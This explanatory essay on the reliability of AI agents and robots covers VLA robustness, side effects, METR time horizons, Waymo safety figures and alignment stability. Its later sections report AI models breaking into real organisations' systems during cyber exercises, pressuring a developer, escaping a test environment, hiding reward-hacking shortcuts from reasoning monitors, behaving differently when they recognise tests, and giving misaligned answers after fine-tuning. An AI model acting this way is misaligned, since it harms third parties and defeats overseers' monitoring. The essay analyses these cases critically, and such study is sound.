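Real workplaces also change in several ways at once. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) first tested two models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, in 18 scenes under each of 268 individual settings, such as particular camera angles, light colours and amounts of error in the arm's movements. On their relative measure, the R-Score, 100 means that a model performs as well as usual and 0 means that it has lost all of its usual performance. The two models' average score stayed between 92 and 103 across the settings for the colour and strength of the light, but ranged from 14 to 89 across those for the robot's starting pose, so the size of the change mattered as much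 as its kind.

Xiao and colleagues then tested 12 models on three combinations of changes. The average R-Score was 16.5 for movement errors with a changed starting pose. It was 8.5 for movement errors with a resized target object, a shifted image and a vertical change to the camera, and 2.9 for a combination of eight changes. These scores are close to a worst case, because the researchers deliberately picked combinations that hurt both of their reference models badly. Ordinary problems in a factory should reduce performance less.

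The R-Score can also mislead a buyer. Under the first combination, the model X-VLA scored 52.4 and π0.5 scored 43.0, so X-VLA kept more of its normal performance. But X-VLA normally succeeded in only 22.9% of attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 57.0%. Multiplying each model's normal success rate by the percentage it kept gives roughly 12% for X-VLA and 25% for π0.5, so π0.5 would still finish about twice as many tasks.

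In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 kinds of disturbance and found that errors in the arm's own movements, from a worn motor for example, were the most harmful. Noise of 2.5% of the maximum movement cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail every time. The researchers suggest that this happens because the training recordings contain few mistakes, so one bad movement puts the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

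### How much a single demonstration can repair

In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide a model into a part that works out where things are and a part that decides how to move. They argue that most of the performance lost when a camera moves comes from the first part. On their account, the new angle distorts its output, so the second part receives the wrong locations even though it still works. If they are right, this loss doesn't show that the policies have learned very little about handling objects.

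Li and colleagues tested this by changing as little of the model as possible. The visual part of π0.5 describes each patch of an image with 2,048 numbers. They froze the whole model and learned one scaling factor and one offset for each of those numbers, a total of 4,096 values in a model with billions. They trained these on one new demonstration per task. Success from unfamiliar camera positions rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million values inside the visual part raised success to 90.8%, about the same as the 90.3% from a standard method that adjusts 467 million values throughout the model.

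This is good evidence that the skill was still there. If π0.5 had lost the ability to grasp, rescaling its visual data could hardly have restored it. Someone has to notice that the camera has moved and record a new demonstration, so the repair wouldn't help an arm whose camera slips during an unattended night shift. It also addresses only vision, so it does little for problems with starting poses, movement errors or ignored instructions. Li and colleagues tried the method on five real tasks and reported consistent success, but gave no success rates for the individual tasks.

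More varied training helps too, though mostly with the kinds of change it includes. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under altered conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. Guo and colleagues found that an existing method for ignoring visual distractions did not help with other disturbances. Their own method, which trains a policy on the most harmful errors in its movements as well as on altered images and instructions, raised π0's success rate by 12.6 points across all 17 disturbances. Xiao and colleagues trained π0.5 on one of their combinations and gained 31.8 points on new scenes, compared with 10.9 from the LIBERO-Plus data, but they tested on only 11 scenes.

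The supervisor can recognise this kind of failure because it appears and disappears as conditions change. If the arm recovers when she closes the blinds or straightens the camera, it already had the skill. She can prevent many such failures without changing the policy, by bolting down the camera, shading the bins and starting the arm from the same pose every time. These measures don't protect a household robot, because people keep moving the furniture.

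### What the instruction leaves out

Suppose someone tells a household robot to carry a box from the hall to the kitchen. A vase stands on the direct route, and nobody has mentioned it. The robot's objective, set by its designers, awards 10 points for delivering the box and subtracts 0.1 points for every second. The direct route takes 20 seconds and earns 8 points, while the way around the vase takes 30 seconds and earns 7. The robot therefore takes the direct route and hits the vase. It can detect the vase and easily walk around it, but its objective subtracts no points for hitting it.

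Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used a similar example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They called the broken vase a negative side effect, meaning harm to the surroundings that the task did not require. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield used the example again in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) and compared the robot's objective to an employment contract.

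Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee takes time, and a court can't enforce a term if nobody can verify whether the worker kept it. A removal worker's contract probably doesn't mention vases either, but a worker who smashed one couldn't defend himself by pointing out that the contract only said to move the box. Law and custom supply implied terms, which the worker roughly knows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a robot's objective is incomplete for much the same reasons, but that the robot has no implied terms to fall back on. They propose that researchers try to build systems that can work out what the surrounding norms would require.

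Designers could instead add penalties to the objective for each kind of damage, but they will always miss something. A penalty of more than 1 point for breaking the vase would make the longer route better, but the designers would also need penalties for the cat, the wet paint and the laptop cable.

Amodei and colleagues discuss a more general remedy, which is to penalise the robot for any change it causes. Suppose the robot loses λ points for each lasting change, including moving the box. The direct route then scores 8 − 2λ, because the robot moves the box and breaks the vase. The longer route scores 7 − λ, and doing nothing scores 0. If λ is less than 1, the robot still breaks the vase. If λ is more than 7, it stays in the hall and delivers nothing. It takes the longer route, as the owner wants, only if λ is between 1 and 7.

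The right range is hard to find in a real house and may not exist, because a simple count of changes treats a broken vase and a moved cushion as equally bad. The designers also have to decide what counts as a change. If they compare the house with how it looked at the start, the robot has a reason to stop the owner from moving things too. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the house with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing.

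Today's language models make part of this problem easier. A model trained on millions of pages about homes can state that people dislike broken vases, unlike a program that has only its point score to go on. But that knowledge may not affect what the agent does. Users in Mittal and colleagues' study complained about software agents that ran on language models and exceeded their requests.

Physical robots can perform worse when given longer instructions, though these are a natural remedy for incomplete ones. The reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus included longer, chattier versions with irrelevant details, and π0.5 lost most of its two-arm success in Colosseum V2 when the wording became unfamiliar. Adding "and mind the vase" could therefore make the robot worse at carrying the box, and it will have no effect if the policy doesn't respond to language.

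Answering a question is often easier for the owner than giving a complete instruction. If a route has probability q of causing damage D, and a question causes the owner inconvenience a, then asking is worthwhile when qD is greater than a. With a 10% chance of breaking a vase worth 50 points, the robot should ask if the inconvenience is less than 5 points. The robot can ask only if it recognises that something might be wrong. When it doesn't, the owner can still limit the damage by keeping it out of the rooms with fragile things.

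Failures of this kind are hard to find in the robot's records, which show that the box was delivered on time. To find them, the owner has to look at what the robot passed on the way.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

An agent with clear instructions and familiar surroundings can still do harm because it has a false belief about where it is. A belief here means whatever an agent's actions and written reasoning treat as true. A robot arm in test mode may swing at full speed because its controller has registered the work area as empty when a technician is leaning in. In 2026 several AI models made a similar mistake with other people's computers.

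Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. The models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the cyberattack safeguards used in its public models. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

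Such cases are hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents, which according to TechSpot involved six runs. That search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The figure of six runs in 141,000 doesn't measure how often a model would attack a real system it came across, because most runs may never have reached one.

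The false statement in the instructions explains why the models started, but not fully why they continued. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* reports that an older model kept going after it began to suspect that its target was real. According to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic most wants a model to recognise a real target and stop without being prompted. The models did not do this consistently. Anthropic also warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents that were not a controlled experiment.

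Even a small suspicion that the target was real should have been enough reason to stop. Let q be the chance that the target is real, g the gain from finishing the exercise and H the harm from attacking a real system. Continuing is worthwhile only if (1 − q)g > qH, or equivalently q < g / (g + H). If the harm is 999 times as large as the gain, the limit is one in a thousand. Suppose a model's initial estimate of q is one in 10,000, and it then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. Its estimate should rise to about 0.2%. This is over the limit, so the model should stop and ask, even though the chance that it is in a simulation is still 99.8%.

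In practice the evidence is less clear, because designers try to make security exercises look real. If convincing company websites are almost as common in exercises as on the internet, seeing one is only weak evidence that the company is real. A model that stopped at every realistic detail would also be useless for testing. These are reasons to give models an easy way to check with someone, but they don't excuse a model that suspects the company is real and carries on.

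Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning, or favouring the conclusion that allows the task to continue, would make additional evidence less useful, since a model can explain away each new sign as part of the exercise. The narrow pursuit of a task resembles the robot and the vase, except that these models could have explained why breaking into a company is wrong.

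A separate case suggests that correcting the false belief would not have been enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model pressured a real software developer to accept harmful code.

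According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. This is a different problem, because a mistaken belief that everything was simulated does not explain why agents would leave an environment they were supposed to stay in.

One way to recognise a failure caused by a mistaken belief is to ask whether the agent's actions would have been acceptable if the belief had been true. The exercise required breaking into a simulated company, which is what the agent believed it was doing. But an agent that already doubts the belief, or knows that it is online, can't use the belief as an excuse.

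Training may make models more careful about such doubts. Newer models behaved better in the AISI's tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AISI disagree about whether this reflects better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. Protections that don't depend on what the agent believes are easier to verify. Testers can confirm that a simulation has no route to the internet, and the AISI no longer enables internet access by default. In the factory, a light curtain stops the arm when the technician leans in, whatever the controller has registered about the work area.

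## Long tasks and long service

A robot arm that packs brackets starts again with each box, so a mistake in one box does not affect the next. In many other delegated jobs, one mistake can spoil the whole result. A software agent that moves a company's records into a new database, for example, may have to get a hundred steps right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the job, the agent completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its jobs. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, it completes 90%.

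Success rates also multiply when a physical robot handles parts that are used in sets. If one wrong bracket makes a set of ten useless, an arm that handles 96% of brackets correctly produces usable sets only 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of the time.

These calculations assume that every step is equally risky and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Both assumptions may be wrong for real agents, which would affect how long a task a person can sensibly hand over.

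### The half-life of an agent

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays people to do most of the tasks, runs an agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

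Agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests a reason, which is that agents often seem to have the skill for each step but struggle to string many steps together. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, turned this idea into a formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. The chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays as a radioactive substance does:

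S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon, or the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 24-hour one. Ord asks why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. It would have to succeed on both days, which is less likely than succeeding on one.

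Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

The agent with the 12-hour half-life has an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours (12 × 0.322) and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes (12 × 0.0145 hours).

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

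A constant hazard rate didn't fit people so well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so it would predict a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation he gave was that the human data mixed strong and weak performers, and the strong ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

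### Why Ord changed his mind

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying lifetimes:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the timescale, and k sets how the hazard rate changes over time. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. Ord was persuaded because every model departed from a constant rate in the same direction. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the one without it.

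With k at 0.6, the hazard rate falls by 24% each time t doubles. For an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon, λ is 12 / (ln 2)^(1/0.6), or 22.1 hours. The 80% horizon is 22.1 × (−ln 0.8)^(1/0.6), or 1.8 hours, less than half the horizon under a constant hazard rate. The 99% horizon is 37 seconds, compared with 10 minutes under a constant rate.

Hamilton estimated that k is about 0.37 for people. The table compares the success rates the formula gives for three workers who all have a 50% horizon of 12 hours and differ only in k.

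| Task length | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | Typical AI model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 93% | 85% |
| 3 hours | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A low k therefore helps on very long tasks and hurts on short ones. According to Ord, newer models have improved mainly through changes in λ that lower the hazard rate at every task length, while k has changed little. If that is right, agents have become less likely to fail, but their success rate still drops off faster than humans' on very long tasks.

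The title of Ord's retraction suggests that an agent gets steadier as it works. The data don't show this directly, because METR records whether an agent completed a task, not when it went wrong. Ord pointed out in his 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard rate by itself. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 3 hours on half of its tasks and 48 hours on the rest, with a constant hazard rate in each group. It would complete 73% of all 3-hour tasks, 45% of 12-hour tasks and 25% of 48-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the 73% would predict 28% at 12 hours and under 1% at 48, so the hazard rate would appear to fall in the combined figures.

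Some of METR's results fit the mixture explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes therefore reflects both steady failures, which an owner can learn to avoid, and erratic ones. An owner should check an agent early if it really gets steadier as it works, but if some jobs are simply beyond it, she should find out which ones and give them to someone else.

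### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

The formulas differ most at high success rates, which are the ones many owners care about most. At the packing example's break-even rate of 91%, an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon can take on tasks of up to 98 minutes if the hazard rate is constant, or 26 minutes if k is 0.6. These limits differ by a factor of about four, and at a 99% success rate they differ by a factor of 17.

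METR's curve, the log-logistic, is a third candidate. Ord reports that it fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Twenty times the 37 seconds would be about 12 minutes. He slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

More testing could help in principle, but the test would be hard to build. On tasks that take a person 37 seconds, the constant-rate formula predicts a failure about once in 1,700 tries and the Weibull once in 100. In a test of 500 different tasks of this length, the constant-rate formula would most likely predict no failures and the Weibull about five. But if five of the tasks had faulty scoring programs, a perfect agent would also appear to fail five times. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring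 it would require many more very short tasks, for which reliable human times are hard to get, and the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks.

A smooth curve fitted to long tasks may also be a poor guide to short ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30. Increasing an agent's horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

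The 12-hour starting point is also uncertain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a human. Applying the two formulas Ord considered to that interval, the model's 99% horizon could be anywhere from 16 seconds to 57 minutes.

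An owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by checking the work along the way. With a constant hazard rate and a 12-hour half-life, each hour of work succeeds 94.4% of the time. If she checks after every hour and has the agent redo any hour that went wrong, it finishes a 12-hour task after 12.7 hours of work on average. If she checks only at the end and has the agent start again after each failure, it needs 24 hours on average. The saving depends on having natural places to stop and on mistakes showing up soon after the agent makes them, and long tasks often lack both.

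### From hours to a working week

METR's earlier set of tasks became too easy to measure the best models, and from May 2026 it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results from a new set with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

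If the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure, is a 40-hour week, the 80% horizon would be about 13 hours with a constant hazard rate and 6 hours with a Weibull model where k is 0.6. If horizons keep growing at the current pace and k doesn't change, a task that agents complete half the time today would reach 80% success in six to ten months. Reaching 99% would take about two years with a constant hazard rate and three with the Weibull model.

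The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

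All of these horizons describe work that someone can check quickly. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved at test design, where METR rated Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

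A likely reason is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well when a program can check each answer within seconds, as in coding and mathematics, but poorly when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was a good choice. METR had only a few judgement tasks, enough to show that a gap exists but not how fast it is closing.

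Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even larger for ordinary work inside AI companies. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he estimates 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes for the tasks their own staff give to AI. Estimates based on METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long.

Those higher estimates come from a general index of model capability, which Naam converts into METR's units, so part of the gap may be conversion error. The companies' staff may also hand over tasks that no agent could complete, an objection Naam addresses. Still, a large gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. Someone delegating an ordinary office task should trust a record of similar tasks more than a horizon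 from software tests.

### A robot that works a whole shift

A packing arm has the opposite problem, because its task is short but repeats all day. Most robot tests don't show how this affects performance, because a researcher resets the objects after each attempt. On a real line nobody does this between boxes, so the bin gets emptier, a dropped bracket stays where it fell, and a crooked box makes the next grip harder.

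Tommoro Robotics, a robotics company, tested for this in *Habilis-β* (2026), which introduced a vision-language-action model of the same name. In its continuous-run test, a robot repeats a task for an hour without a reset after each success. When it runs out of time on an attempt, or an operator has to stop it, the testers record an intervention, reset the robot and let it carry on. They report two results:

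tasks per hour = completed tasks / hours of running

mean time between interventions = running time / number of interventions

In the physical test, a humanoid robot picked up one object with each hand from bins that held more than 100 jumbled objects, then dropped both into a box moving on a conveyor. The table gives the results for Habilis-β and for π0.5 with two kinds of training.

| Model and training | Tasks per hour | Seconds between interventions | Success rate |
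|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary demonstrations | 19 | 46 | 19.6% |
| π0.5, continuous recordings and free play | 79 | 95 | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137 | 82.7% |

Ordinary demonstrations stop when the task succeeds, so they don't show how one cycle leads into the next. The continuous recordings show a person doing the task repeatedly, including the mess that builds up. In the free-play recordings, people steer the robot with no set goal, regrasping and repositioning things along the way. Training on both kinds of recording more than tripled the success rate of π0.5 on the same robot. The company added them at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

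Even Habilis-β, which had the best of these results, needed help about 26 times in its one-hour test. At that rate, it would need help about 210 times in an eight-hour shift. If each intervention took one minute, a person would spend three and a half hours of the shift helping a single robot. Tommoro Robotics was also testing its own product, and an operator decided when an attempt had failed.

The time between interventions can be misleading when robots work at different speeds. In simulation, the company trained Habilis-β to move faster whenever it wasn't touching anything. Output rose from 251 to 573 tasks an hour and the success rate rose slightly, but the time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds because the faster robot made more attempts and so failed more often per hour. It needed one intervention for roughly every six completed tasks, while the slower version needed one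 for every five. Interventions per completed task is the fairer measure for an owner who pays per box, but the time between interventions may matter more to one who has a single helper to cover ten robots.

The humanoid robot in the Mercedes-Benz trial succeeded 96% of the time. At an assumed pace of one cycle a minute, it would make 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift and fail about 19 times, or once every 25 minutes. If failures were independent, the chance of a shift without any would be 0.96⁴⁸⁰, or about one in 300 million.

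Whether 19 failures are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. At the stakes of the packing example, the shift would still earn 2,400 units, because the gains from 461 good boxes exceed the losses from 19 bad ones at 90 units each. A robot that notices its hand is empty and tries again may need no help at all. One that jams the line with each failure would need someone's help 19 times. We can't tell from the 96% success rate alone which case is closer to the truth. To average one failure a shift, the robot would need a success rate of 99.8%. To average one failure in a month of 20 shifts, it would need 99.99%.

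### Proving that a rare failure is rare

A factory can measure a 4% failure rate in a day or two. Injuries have to be far rarer than that, and the rarer a failure is, the longer it takes to show that it is rare. Suppose the arm has run n cycles without an injury. If the true chance of an injury per cycle were r, a clean record of that length would have a probability of (1 − r)^n. The usual 95% standard rules out any r that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − r)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives an upper limit of very nearly

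r = 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the supervisor needs three million cycles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that the arm injures someone less than once in a million cycles. At 480 cycles a shift and three shifts a day, one arm would take 5.7 years. A hundred arms could do it in three weeks, but only if they worked in conditions as varied as those in later use. A hundred arms running the same policy in one hall, under the same lighting, would mostly repeat the same test.

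A single injury in n cycles raises the upper limit on the injury rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The supervisor then needs about 4.7 million cycles, rather than 3 million, to support a claim of at most one injury per million cycles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale.

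Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has since covered almost that distance in ordinary service. By September 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the company's own count. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

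Critics question whether the comparison is like for like. Waymo chooses where its cars operate and can take them off the road in bad weather. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with poor brakes, so a sober adult in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. Robotaxi companies also have to report even slight collisions, while many drivers never tell the police about theirs. Researchers therefore adjust the human figures upwards, and the size of the advantage depends partly on that adjustment.

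These distortions would have to be large to account for Waymo's whole advantage. An 82% reduction means Waymo had 18 injury crashes for every 100 in the human benchmark. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have 36 for every 100. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear, or more than three times too high in the insurers' study. An error of that size seems unlikely, so the evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes where they operate is strong, though it doesn't show how they would do on icy rural roads.

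Deaths, however, are too rare for 271 million miles to show that Waymo's cars are at least as safe as human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the rule of three would put the upper limit of their death rate at 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to show that its cars were at least as safe.

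The rule of three also assumes that the same system drove every mile. Waymo has changed its software and its cars over the years, and a clean record is weak evidence about an agent whose aims have since shifted. Restarting the count after every update would be stricter, but it would make it almost impossible to prove anything about a system that changes every few weeks. It would be more practical to give old miles some weight if the new version did at least as well as the old one in simulations of past near-misses, and to watch the first few million miles of each version more closely.

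## Whether a system that looks aligned stays aligned

An agent's past performance is a guide to its future behavior only if its aims stay the same. Suppose the supervisor replaces the counter that rewarded empty boxes with a better signal, retrains the packing arm and watches it fill 500 boxes in a row. Those 500 boxes don't establish on their own that the arm now aims at full boxes and will still do so next year, after two software updates and with three other robots on the line.

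An agent looks aligned if it behaves acceptably in a finite set of behavioural tests. It is stable if it keeps the same aims under a stated class of perturbations and over a stated time. An agent's aims are a summary of what it would do across many situations, including untested ones. A tester can check the claim that an agent keeps to its goal through 30 steps of contrary messages, but not a claim of stability that specifies neither the perturbations nor the time.

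To get from looking aligned to staying aligned in use, the supervisor needs five premises:

1. The test scores track what the agent does, and training hasn't merely changed what shows up in them.
2. The agent behaves in real use as it does in tests.
3. Later training leaves its aims alone.
4. Contact with other agents leaves its aims alone.
5. A long stretch of work leaves its aims alone.

If she gives each premise a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If a premise is false, the 500 good boxes are a poor reason to expect more of them, but that doesn't show that the arm will go back to empty boxes.

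Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

### When training changes the measure

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training also penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty just as well by mentioning fewer shortcuts as by taking fewer.

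*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google unintentionally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording related to cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

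Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, judging by the features of its solutions, 126 at the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention then rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. That 10% fall is too small to explain the 61% fall in suspicious wording, so the model may also have discussed its remaining shortcuts more briefly or in less suspicious words. Anyone who counted only suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

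The run was small and wasn't part of any production model's training, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the amount of cheating-related wording stayed roughly the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar in 2025, when they made a model's training reward depend partly on a monitor of its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to.

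Google's policy is not to penalize written reasoning. The supervisor can likewise avoid training the arm on readings from the scale under the belt. If she does train on them, she needs another check that has no influence on the training, such as opening a few boxes by hand.

### Tests that an agent can recognise

A worker who knows which day the inspector is coming may behave perfectly on that day. The corresponding worry about AI models is that they recognise tests and behave better in them. To see how much this could matter, let r be the rate of misconduct in real use and w the share of tests that a model recognises. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, so testers observe a rate of

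observed rate = (1 − w)r

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If evaluators observe misconduct in 1% of tests and the model recognises 80% of the tests, the real rate of misconduct is 5%. If it recognises every test, evaluators will observe no misconduct, whatever the real rate is.

w is hard to measure because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to measure it from the model's internal activity. They trained one copy of a model to turn that activity into a short text, and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the text alone. If the reconstruction is more accurate, the text must contain more information about the activity. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases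 where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

Other methods supported these findings, but the findings show that the model sometimes recognised a test, not that it would have behaved worse if it hadn't. The formula assumes the worst case. A model that behaves well whether or not it suspects a test would have the same misconduct rate in both settings, and testers can look for this by comparing its behaviour in tests it seems to recognise with its behaviour in tests it doesn't.

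Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide even when no penalty is applied to it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic gives this as one reason for developing monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Training a model to satisfy those monitors could make them unreliable, as Google's penalty did to the wording count.

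### When later training changes more than intended

Owners often fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own examples. They usually expect to change one skill and leave the others unchanged.

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues found an exception in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples was about ethics or AI's place in society. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

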